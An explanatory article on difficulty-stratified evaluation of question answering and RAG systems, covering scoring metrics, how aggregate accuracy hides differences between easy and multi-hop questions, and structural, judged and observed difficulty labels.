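# Difficulty-stratified evaluation of question answering systems

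## Question answering systems and how they are scored

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually a name, a date, a number or a short sentence. Researchers test the system on a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and compare each answer with a reference answer they collected beforehand. They usually report aggregate accuracy, the share of questions the system answered correctly. Difficulty-stratified evaluation uses the same questions and marking, but researchers sort the questions by difficulty before the test and report a separate accuracy for each group.

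### One fact or several

To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", someone who did not know would look up who directed the film (Steven Spielberg) and then when Spielberg was born (1946). Researchers call each step from a known thing to a new fact about it a hop, so this question has two hops. Any question that requires combining two or more facts is a multi-hop question. "Who directed *Jaws*?" and "In what year was Steven Spielberg born?" are single-hop questions because one fact is enough to answer each.

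The two-hop question doesn't name Spielberg, but the second lookup requires his name. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call this kind of intermediate entity a "bridge entity" in *HotpotQA*, a dataset of about 113,000 questions written from Wikipedia articles. In their example, which asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. They sorted 100 of their questions by hand and found that 42 required identifying a bridge entity first. Other questions compare two things, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. These also require two facts, but a person could look them up in either order.

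### A question's path through a RAG system

A language model can answer the *Jaws* question from what it learned in training, or it can look things up first. The standard way to look things up is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), a retriever fetches passages from a collection, and a language model writes an answer from them. Many papers call this language model the generator, and others call it the reader.

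Before anyone asks a question, engineers cut the documents into chunks, short passages that the system can compare and fetch one by one. Lewis and colleagues cut all of English Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. *GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin, 2025), a test of RAG systems on news articles, used chunks of 128 to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 50 tokens. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut separates a fact from the sentence that explains it.

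A neural network then turns every chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its training pushes texts about similar matters towards similar lists, so that a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists q and c, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q · c is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |c| are the lengths of the arrows. A value near 1 means the arrows point nearly the same way.

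The same network turns each question into an embedding. The retriever ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question and passes on the top few. *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) uses K for the number of chunks passed on, and *GRADE* set it to ten. The reader receives the question and those chunks and writes an answer.

For the *Jaws* question, the most similar chunks will probably be about the film, starting with the opening of an encyclopedia article, which names Spielberg, and then perhaps passages on the cast, the shooting and the sequels. Spielberg's date of birth is in a biography, in a chunk that may not mention *Jaws*. If that chunk ranks eighth, the reader receives both facts and can combine them, but if it ranks fortieth, the reader receives the director's name without the year. The retriever searches using only the wording of the question, which doesn't include the most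 useful search term, "Spielberg".

The reader may still write "1946" because it learned the date in training. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people had typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the fetched passages contained it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the search worked.

A reader that has both facts may still combine them incorrectly. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called step-by-step reasoning or chain of thought. For example, a model might write that the director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg and that Spielberg was born in 1946, so the answer is 1946. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning*, credit this technique with much of the improvement in how language models reason.

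### Answering from memory, and searching more than once

Researchers also test models without giving them documents, which is called closed-book answering. The model can use only what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the network. In 2020, the best closed-book model that Lewis and colleagues listed for Natural Questions had 11 billion parameters and got 36.6% right. Their RAG system, which retrieves documents, got 44.5% right with a 400-million-parameter reader.

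*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions meant to test only a model's memory. Most are about obscure facts, such as the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and only 7.3% require several steps. A model can fail almost any of the others by not knowing one fact, which is a different problem from failing to connect two facts.

Agents are at the other end. In these systems, the model decides when to search and what to search for. An agent can look up the director of *Jaws* and then search for Steven Spielberg's date of birth. The second search is easy because the query now includes his name. Early RAG systems typically searched once per question, according to *ITER* (2026). *T-Search* (2026) traces the move to repeated searching back to multi-hop questions, for which a search on the original question may not find the answer.

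Repeated searching can improve both document retrieval and final answers. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), a single search scored 8.4% on recall at rank one, the share of the wanted documents that the top result covers. Letting a model use the search tools repeatedly raised that to 43.5% with GPT-5-mini and 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) measured final answers, using the same small 7-billion-parameter model across seven benchmarks. The model averaged 31.5% from memory alone, 48.0% with one search, and 69.3% as an agent trained to judge when to search. The training seems to have mattered a good deal, since two agents that relied on prompting alone averaged 39.0% and 48.1%, no real improvement on a single search. The trained agent made about 1.2 searches per single-hop question and 2.2 per multi-hop question, roughly what the number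 of hops would predict.

Stronger models now do well on much harder searches. In August 2026 OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested four models on BrowseComp, a set of questions that do not contain useful search terms. It allowed them 1, 5 or 25 rounds of searching. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 89.0% at 25 rounds.

### Marking an answer

Somebody, or something, has to decide whether each answer is right. The two oldest methods still in wide use compare words, and their usual definitions come from *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Exact match gives a mark of 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. Token overlap, or F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the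 reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer to the *Jaws* question is "1946" and a system replies "He was born in 1946", which a person would mark as fully correct. Exact match gives the reply 0. One of the reply's five words is in the reference, so P is 1/5. The reference's only word is in the reply, so R is 1. F1 is therefore 0.33.

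Word overlap can also give too much credit to a wrong answer. If the question had asked for the full date, with "December 18, 1946" as the reference, the wrong answer "December 18, 1947" would share two words out of three and score 0.67, twice the score of the correct sentence above. *ListQA* (2026) describes the same fault in a related overlap measure, which gave credit for an answer with the wrong year. F1 also penalises answers that mean the same as the reference but are worded differently. In an example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), "Fifty years" scores 0.5 against a reference of "50 years".

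These quirks can change average scores across a whole benchmark. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the instruction for how to answer questions about long conversations. Average F1 ranged from 18.7% with one prompt to 52.9% with another that asked for terse answers. The researchers attributed the whole difference to wordiness.

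One fix is to accept any answer that contains the reference text, as Sun and colleagues did. If the reference is "1946", this method accepts "He was born in 1946", but it also accepts "either 1946 or 1947", which doesn't choose between the two years.

The other fix is to have a second language model mark the answers. This model, called the judge, receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, sometimes with the source passage, and marks the system's answer correct or incorrect. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared each method's marks with human marks on 1,288 answers. Exact match had a correlation of 0.22 with the human marks and F1 had one of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of three judge models reached 0.85. The choice of method can change a system's score greatly. One model's answers to HotpotQA questions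 scored 7.1% by exact match and 84.6% by the best judge.

Judges also make mistakes, so some apparent system failures are grading errors. Ho and colleagues found that their judge was good at grading numbers but weaker on job titles. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade the same responses ten times, then read the ones it graded least consistently. The disagreements came partly from hedged answers and from numerical near-misses, such as an answer of 180 stars per hour where the reference was 200. They rewrote the judge's instructions to state an acceptable range for each numerical answer.

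### From marks to one figure

Turning the marks into an accuracy is plain averaging. If a benchmark has N questions and question i receives the mark s(i), then

aggregate accuracy = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)] / N

With exact match or a judge, each answer scores 0 or 1, and the average is the percentage of questions answered correctly. F1 scores can be fractions, so their average measures the typical overlap with the reference answers, and an average of 60% does not mean that six answers in ten were right. Many questions in *SQuAD* have several reference answers, and the average uses the best score against any of them. Every question counts equally. Sun and colleagues applied this rule across their seven benchmarks, so the benchmarks with the most questions dominate their overall score.

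Refusals complicate scoring. Haas and colleagues sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, then combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They also call the result F1 because the formula is the same, but it does not measure word overlap. On Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, which tracks newer models on these questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when given only the question. Haiku therefore could not have scored above 18% on plain accuracy, however many questions it could have answered correctly. In August 2026 Epoch AI began instructing models not to abstain.

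The averaging also treats all questions as equally hard, as Lee and colleagues object, so the final score does not show whether the errors fell on questions like "Who directed *Jaws*?" or on those that need a second fact. In difficulty-stratified evaluation, each question gets a difficulty label before the system's answers are scored. Questions with the same label form a stratum, and the sum above then covers one stratum at a time, so a wrong answer to a question that needs two facts lowers only the score for that question's stratum. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark on Indian financial regulation whose annotators marked 160 items as easy, 182 as medium and 64 as hard, according to the number of reasoning steps each required.

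## What an average accuracy leaves out

In the benchmark on Indian financial regulation, 64 of the 406 items are hard. A system that failed all 64 and answered every other item correctly would have an aggregate accuracy of 84%. A system that failed 64 easy items instead would have the same accuracy, but it would suit different users and need different repairs.

### The argument and what it depends on

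The case for reporting each stratum separately has four premises:

- Accuracy differs between strata.
- The test's mix of easy and hard questions differs from the mix that users ask.
- Failures in different strata need different remedies.
- Researchers can label the strata reliably.

If all four hold, aggregate accuracy poorly predicts how often a system will be right in use and is a poor guide to what engineers should fix. Reporting accuracy at each difficulty level helps with both.

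The argument holds without some of these premises, but it fails if accuracy is the same in every stratum, because the average then equals that accuracy for any mix of questions and splitting the results adds nothing. If accuracy varies and users ask the same mix of questions as the test, the average correctly predicts the overall error rate. But engineers still can't tell from it which questions cause the errors, and someone with a hard question can't tell how far to trust the answer. If a single remedy worked in every stratum, such as switching to a larger model, engineers could choose it without breaking down the results, but they would still need the breakdown to predict accuracy on a different mix.

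Unreliable difficulty labels undermine both uses. Suppose a system answers 98% of single-hop questions and 45% of multi-hop questions correctly, but a fifth of the questions in each stratum belong in the other. If the system answers the misplaced questions as accurately as others of their true type, its measured accuracies will be 87.4% and 55.6%, and the measured gap will be about 32 points instead of 53. If labels were assigned at random, the gap would disappear, and researchers would wrongly conclude that difficulty made no difference.

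### The average as a weighted sum

Let w(k) be the share of the test's questions that fall in stratum k, and a(k) the system's accuracy on them. With K strata,

aggregate accuracy = w(1) × a(1) + w(2) × a(2) + … + w(K) × a(K)

A system's overall accuracy is exactly the weighted average of its accuracies in the difficulty strata, where each stratum's weight is its share of the questions. This holds because the number of correct answers on the whole test is the sum of the correct answers in each stratum. The shares depend only on which questions the benchmark's makers chose.

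A system that scores 98% on single-hop questions and 45% on multi-hop questions averages 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 45% = 92.7% on a test where 10% of the questions are multi-hop. If 40% are multi-hop, the same system averages 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 45% = 76.8%. Each extra percentage point of multi-hop questions lowers its average by 0.53 points, because its two accuracies are 53 points apart.

Real benchmarks differ by more than this. With the same two accuracies, a test made up entirely of multi-hop questions, as HotpotQA was meant to be, would give 45%. A test with 7.3% multi-hop questions, the share in SimpleQA Verified, would give 94.1%.

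Convenience often influences which questions end up in a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 12% took all their items from easily obtained datasets, and another 27% took some of their items from such datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These findings give little reason to expect the share of multi-hop questions in a benchmark to match the share in actual use, though they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

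An operator can correct for the difference by labelling a sample of users' questions and putting the share of each kind into the formula. If a quarter of users' questions were multi-hop, the system above should answer about 85% of all their questions correctly. This correction adjusts only for how often each kind of question comes up. It assumes that users' multi-hop questions are about as hard as the benchmark's, which may be false for a hospital or a law firm. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that current benchmarks cannot give assurances about performance in different domains or for different groups of users.

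Each question type's share of the test also determines how much an improvement adds to the average. On the test where a tenth of the questions are multi-hop, raising single-hop accuracy from 98% to 100% adds 1.8 points, and raising multi-hop accuracy from 45% to 65% adds 2.0. A team that watched only the average would see two nearly equal gains, although one removed the last few errors on easy questions and the other let the system correctly answer 20 more of every 100 multi-hop questions.

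### When two systems change places

Suppose system P answers 99% of single-hop and 40% of multi-hop questions correctly, and system Q answers 93% and 60%. Which one has the higher average depends on the test:

| Share of multi-hop questions | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| 23% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 40% | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

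If m is the share of multi-hop questions, P's average accuracy is 99 − 59m and Q's is 93 − 33m. The averages are equal when 6 = 26m, at a multi-hop share of about 23%, even though the systems have quite different profiles. In general, if one system leads by g points on single-hop questions and the other by h points on multi-hop questions, their ranking reverses at a multi-hop share of g / (g + h). P's single-hop lead of 6 points is less than a third of Q's multi-hop lead of 20, yet P has the higher average on any test where less than about 23% of the questions are multi-hop.

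The mix can't change the order if one system leads in every stratum. Call the leader R and the other system S. Subtracting S's weighted sum from R's gives

R's lead = w(1) × [a(1) for R − a(1) for S] + … + w(K) × [a(K) for R − a(K) for S]

Every bracket is positive and no share is negative, so the total is positive. R therefore has a higher average than S on any test that both take in full.

System R can be more accurate than system S in every difficulty stratum and still have a lower average, solely because their tests contain different mixes of questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Suppose R answers 95% of single-hop and 50% of multi-hop questions correctly, and S answers 90% and 40%. If R's developer uses a test with 60% multi-hop questions, R scores 68%. If S's developer uses a test with only 10% multi-hop questions, S scores 85%.

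Benchmarks with the same name don't always contain the same questions. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran 14 published benchmarks on three models and compared the results question by question. For one benchmark, their run and the official run followed the same recipe but selected different examples from the same source data, which they traced to a change in the order of the rows.

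Refusals can produce the same reversal on a shared test if researchers count only the questions that a system attempted. Suppose the test has 60 single-hop and 40 multi-hop questions. R attempts all of them and gets 57 single-hop and 20 multi-hop questions right, which is 77%. S attempts all the single-hop questions and gets 54 right, but it attempts only five multi-hop questions and gets two right, so it scores 56 out of 65, or 86%. S scores higher because it skipped most of the hard questions, even though R was more accurate on the attempted questions of each kind. If researchers count all 100 questions, R scores 77% and S scores 56%.

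### The call for breakdowns, and reporting since

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued against relying on averages. One of their examples was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They pointed out that its accuracy would rise sharply if it were retested on light-skinned faces alone, although its ability would not have changed.

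Burnell and colleagues also objected to the unexamined choice of weights, and wanted researchers to explain the weights they used. Every average uses weights, even a simple one, which weights all tasks equally. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had a leaderboard that combined the tasks into one overall score. In a simple average of this kind, a task about understanding sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning.

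They asked researchers to break results down by difficulty and by any other feature known or suspected to affect performance, and to build benchmarks that vary those features systematically. They also wanted researchers to publish the result and annotations for every test item so that others could analyze the results in their own ways. An earlier analysis they cited had found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They acknowledged that annotation is slow and that small slices of data can show patterns that are only chance. They advised choosing the important features in advance where possible.

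Since then, the tools for sharing results have changed more than the way researchers report them. In June 2026 Batzner and colleagues wrote that researchers still often reduce results to aggregate scores in a table and that standardised data on individual examples are rare. They have built a shared format and a public repository, which held more than 200,000 aggregate results by May 2026. Contributors can, but do not have to, attach a file with the prompt, output and score for each question, the data needed to calculate accuracy by stratum later.

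*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audits about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. It describes the typical report as a model, a benchmark and a score. Almost every current benchmark has internal divisions that this format leaves out. For example, MATH, a set of mathematics problems, has separate parts for algebra, number theory and geometry, which differ in difficulty. The paper proposes tracing each score to the exact part of the benchmark that produced it. In its example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" came from MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark.

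They found that 96.5% of the model and metric combinations they checked lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. They also found that 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had a score from only one organisation. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures mostly concern missing settings and missing checks, so they are only indirect evidence about how often researchers publish breakdowns by difficulty, but they do show that readers usually have little information besides the score.

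### If the rankings agree anyway

The strongest objection to stratified reporting, which a good deal of evidence supports, is that cases like P and Q may be rare. Many people use benchmarks only to choose between systems, and an average is enough for that if the same systems score highest on both easy and hard questions.

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared 20 ways of building a question answering model on 32 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks they calculated Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings. SQuAD, which consists mostly of questions about single passages, and HotpotQA had a τ of 0.92, so about 96% of model pairs were in the same order on both. The τ between Natural Questions and DROP,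 a benchmark of numerical reasoning, was lower at 0.69. Values were low for bAbI, a set of artificial tasks on which most models were either nearly perfect or close to guessing.

The study is limited as evidence about finished systems. Liu and colleagues trained each model separately on every benchmark before testing it there, so they compared designs and training methods, whereas a buyer compares systems that are already trained. They note that a model trained only on SQuAD does badly on other benchmarks. Their models also received a passage containing the answer, so a failed search could not affect the ranking.

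The same measure gave a very different result in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023), which tested six types of model on 18 sets of examples. Most of the sets were designed to check whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. The average τ between sets was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of sets exceeded 0.7. One dataset asks a model to turn commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a list of actions. On its ordinary test set, the models BART and T5 scored 99.1% and 94.9%. On a set that used "jump" in combinations missing from the training data, BART scored 0.4% and T5 scored 95.0%. This is a real and extreme case of P and Q, but the tasks were to translate sentences into formal commands and queries, so the result doesn't carry over directly to question answering.

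Studies of recent language models mostly support the objection. The research organisation Epoch AI compared rankings on 17 current benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Correlations were nearly as strong between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind.

Other researchers have looked for a common factor, a single number per model that would account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One way to look for it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captured about half of the variation. In Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it captured 90% across five benchmarks and 19 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*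 (2026) describes an earlier study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6%.

Models can have separate abilities as well as a general factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested six possible structures on data from more than 4,000 models. The structure that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that larger models could improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

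Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlation. Agreement may be weaker among models of about the same age, which are the ones buyers usually choose between. Krakauer grouped models by period and found that the common factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived. The later figure is weak evidence at most because it comes from only four models.

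The common factor could also weaken the premise that different failures need different remedies. If one underlying ability governs performance on every kind of question, improving it should help everywhere. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" world. In its alternative, the "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately and customers expect them to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look similar in both. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern, in which Claude models released up to mid-2025 were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. If developers have to improve each ability separately, they need to know which one is behind.

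Even when every stratum ranks the systems in the same order, the average doesn't show how accurate they are in each stratum. Suppose five systems score 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 95% on single-hop questions, and 50%, 45%, 40%, 35% and 30% on multi-hop questions. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 1, but the best system still fails half the multi-hop questions. Principal component analysis has the same limitation, because it begins by subtracting each benchmark's average score. A common factor could explain all the variation between models whether their multi-hop accuracy averaged 40% or 90%. The average is therefore enough to choose among the five systems, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the best one for multi-hop questions also needs its accuracy on those questions.

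## How a question gets its difficulty label

Researchers label a question's difficulty in at least three ways. A structural label is based on how the question is built, such as the number of facts needed to answer it. A judged label is an estimate made by people or language models after reading the question. An observed label is based on test results, so a question counts as hard if many systems get it wrong.

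A question can be easy by one measure and hard by another. One question in ARC, a set of school science questions, asks students to choose what happens when a force pushes a ball rolling along the ground in the direction it is already moving. It takes one step to work out that the ball speeds up, and ARC lists the question as third-grade material. But when Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked ARC's questions by the results of 5,611 language models, this question was in the hardest tenth. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all got it wrong. The same three models correctly answered an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river, which ranked in the easiest tenth.

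### Labels from a question's structure

Researchers can compute a structural label before testing any system, and another team can repeat the calculation. Hop count is the simplest example. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses rarity instead. Its benchmark, Bio-VQA, has 1.86 million questions about photographs of living things, many of which ask for the organism's species, family or other biological group. At each level of classification, the researchers counted the images of every group in TreeOfLife-200M, the source of the photographs. They labeled questions about the most photographed third of groups easy, those about the least photographed third hard, and the rest medium.

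This calculation uses only the correct answer and the image counts, so no model's performance affects it. But rarity is a guess about what models saw in training, and it doesn't account for the photograph, so a rare bird with unmistakable plumage is labeled hard and a blurred picture of a common sparrow is labeled easy. For another task, deciding whether two photographs show the same animal, Rayeed and colleagues chose easy and hard pairs by comparing image embeddings, so a neural network influenced those labels.

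Other researchers combine several features in a formula. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, did this for CRYSTAL, a benchmark of 6,372 questions about images. Each question comes with a list of reference steps that lead to the answer. Its complexity score is

c = 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × length + 0.2 × wording + 0.2 × type

Here "steps" is the rescaled number of reference steps, and "length" reflects how long the question is. "Wording" reflects markers such as "if", "because", comparisons and negations. "Type" adjusts for the kind of question, so a "why" question scores higher than a counting question. A question is easy if c is below 0.27 and hard if c is at least 0.42. About 49% of the questions are easy, 44% medium and 7% hard.

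A question that scores 0.5 for steps and 0.2 on each of the other terms has a c of 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32, which makes it medium. Another question with the same number of steps but 0.4 on each of the other terms has a c of 0.44, which makes it hard. The labels depend on the weights as well as the features, so different weights would move questions between strata.

Barrios and Jin kept model predictions out of the formula to prevent what they call "circular evaluation bias". However, four language models drafted the reference steps, which a fifth model and human annotators then checked. Some of the 20 models that Barrios and Jin tested come from the same families as those four, so the labels depend partly on how models similar to some of those tested break up a problem.

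*OneSearch-VL* (2026), which covers research agents that work with images and video, has a formula in which one feature dominates:

d = 10w + h + 0.1f

Each question's score is 10w + h + 0.1f, where h is the number of hops, f is the number of facts, and w is 0 for a single lookup, 1 for multi-hop retrieval, and 2 for operations that combine several starting points. A multi-hop question with nine hops and nine facts scores 10 + 9 + 0.9 = 19.9. A question that combines several starting points, with only two hops and three facts, scores 20 + 2 + 0.3 = 22.3. The cutoff for hard is 22.2, so the nine-hop question is medium and the two-hop question is hard. When several questions tie at a cutoff, the researchers divide them between the neighbouring groups to keep the sizes equal, so two questions with the same score can get different labels. They describe the labels as relative complexity of evidence,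 not as a calibrated measure of what people find hard.

### Labels from judgment

A person reading a question can notice things these formulas leave out, such as how faint a sign of disease is on a scan. The rubric in *MedEvo* (2026), a system for medical reasoning, has five levels, from level 1 for obvious findings in a single kind of image to level 5 for highly complex or disputed cases that need specialist knowledge. Rarity alone can't put a question at level 5, whereas in Bio-VQA it determines the label. One failed attempt by a model doesn't determine the level either. The rater must record a reason for each decision.

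Language models can also rate the questions. *XDomainBench* (2026) has three models rate each question for accuracy, quality and fluency while the benchmark is being built, and uses a formula to turn the combined rating into a difficulty score. The ratings don't depend on the system that is later tested. However, these criteria seem to measure how good a text is more than how hard a question is to answer.

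Another weakness of ratings on a fixed scale is that one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Asking which of two questions is harder avoids this. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) collected about 77,000 such comparisons on a pool of more than 4,000 investment research questions, and released 220 of the questions. For each pair, three language models judged which question would take a financial analyst more effort and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Their instructions listed five considerations: how widely the analyst must search, how deep the reasoning goes, how many companies or other entities are involved, how long a period the question covers, and how ambiguous it is.

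To turn the comparisons into scores, Zhang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that others have since used to rank chatbots. Every question i gets a difficulty score θ(i), and the chance that a judge picks i as harder than j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i judged harder than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − θ(j)))

Two questions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. In the published examples, a question about which American companies have exposure to robotics scored 3.7, and one about what four electric utilities had said over the past year about demand growth scored 5.4. The utilities question leads by 1.7, so the model gives it an 85% chance of winning.

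The computer starts with trial scores and adjusts them to make the actual judgments as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a total penalty. Each judgment adds −ln(P), where P is the probability that the current scores give to that judgment. With the scores above, a verdict that the utilities question is harder adds 0.17, and the opposite verdict adds 1.87. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each penalty by 0.3, 1.0 or 1.3 according to the judges' confidence, so close calls count for less. They also added a small penalty for scores far from zero, which keeps the score of a question judged harder in every comparison from rising without limit.

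The fit can rank two questions that no judge compared directly, because each was compared with other questions. It can also put several benchmarks on one scale. Zhang and colleagues paired questions from three other finance benchmarks with questions from their own pool. All 150 questions from FinanceBench, which involves looking up facts in company filings, fell in the easy group. Dividing each benchmark into thirds would have labeled 50 of them hard.

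The scores were fairly stable. Swapping the order of the two questions in 20,000 pairs changed 7% of the combined verdicts, and each judge's scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with the combined scores. But about one question in five was so close to a cutoff that its label could easily change.

Stable scores could still be wrong if all three judges shared a mistaken idea of what is hard. The researchers therefore compared the scores with the time experts had taken on 27 questions from one of the other benchmarks. The median time rose from 20 minutes in the easiest quarter to 40, 45 and then 60 minutes in the hardest. They also tested their own company's system, which met 80% of the essential grading criteria on easy questions, 63% on medium ones and 37% on hard ones. Both results support the labels, although the first covers only 27 questions and the second only one system.

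### Labels from results

To get observed labels, researchers often use item response theory, which test makers developed to measure students and exam questions together. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares a system with a question instead of comparing two questions. A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number a, known as discrimination, sets how sharply the chance changes on either side of that point. For a system with an ability of 1, the chances are:

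| Discrimination (a) | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

A question with high discrimination separates strong systems from weak ones well, because nearly every system whose ability is above the question's difficulty gets it right and nearly every system whose ability is below it gets it wrong.

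Researchers start with a grid of right and wrong answers and estimate every system's ability and every question's difficulty at once. Estimating them together is most useful when different systems have answered different questions. Suppose weak systems with an ability of −1 answer one question correctly half the time, and strong systems with an ability of 2 answer a different question correctly half the time. Both questions have a raw success rate of 50%, but their difficulties are −1 and 2.

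Kordi and colleagues applied the method to six datasets, using published results from 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset. They sorted the questions in each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fixed the parameter *a* at 1 for every question because more flexible versions gave odd results. One version allowed for questions that even the best models sometimes miss. It placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, because this allowance could explain the failures even if the questions were not very difficult.

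An observed label reflects anything that makes models fail, even if it has little to do with the subject. One high-school statistics question in the hardest tenth asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a margin of error of 2.5%. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up. The answer options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a model can get the statistics right and still choose the wrong answer by rounding down. A question with a mistake in its answer key would also look extremely hard.

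Observed labels can also go out of date. The models used to produce these labels date from 2025 or earlier, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that each question's difficulty may change as models' abilities change.

### The circularity objection

If questions are labeled hard because models fail them, then models fail hard questions by definition. Such a label can produce a gap in accuracy between strata even when every question is equally hard. Suppose five models each have a 70% chance of answering any question on a test correctly, independently of one another. A researcher labels a question hard if three or fewer of the five get it right, and easy otherwise. By chance alone, each model's answers will then average about 86% correct on the "easy" questions and 52% on the "hard" ones.

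The usual solution is to set the labels using models other than the one being tested. A sixth model with the same 70% chance of answering correctly, whose answers were not used for labelling, would score about 70% in both groups, and the false gap would disappear. If a gap remains for a held-out model, the labels predict something about its performance. Kordi and colleagues ran this check with two Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate difficulty. Both models' accuracy fell as the groups became harder.

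Using held-out models makes the prediction fair but doesn't explain it. Models trained on similar data may share weaknesses, so a label based on one set of models can predict another set's failures without showing whether the cause is a missing fact, a failed search or a reasoning error. A structural label is more likely to give engineers that information, which they need to fix the system.

There is some evidence that observed labels also matter when deciding how to improve a system. Kordi and colleagues trained seven models on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the others. Accuracy usually improved most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference in difficulty grew, and it sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Training on hard questions often did not improve accuracy on easy ones. This supports the premise that different strata need different remedies,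 though the pattern varied between datasets, and training on ARC made almost no difference to accuracy on any group.

Researchers should fix the difficulty labels before they score the system, whichever kind of label they choose. Otherwise they can move the cutoffs after seeing the results and make the decline in accuracy on harder questions look steeper or gentler. Fixed labels also make results comparable over time. If each new model's answers changed the labels, an older system's accuracy on hard questions could rise or fall without any change in its answers.

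### Difficulty for people and for models

Most people judge a question's difficulty by how hard they would find it themselves. Kordi and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing the difficulties they observed with school grades, expert ratings, question and answer lengths, and the number of reasoning steps. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. Most of the correlations were weak. One of the highest was 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. For the number of steps in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it was −0.08.

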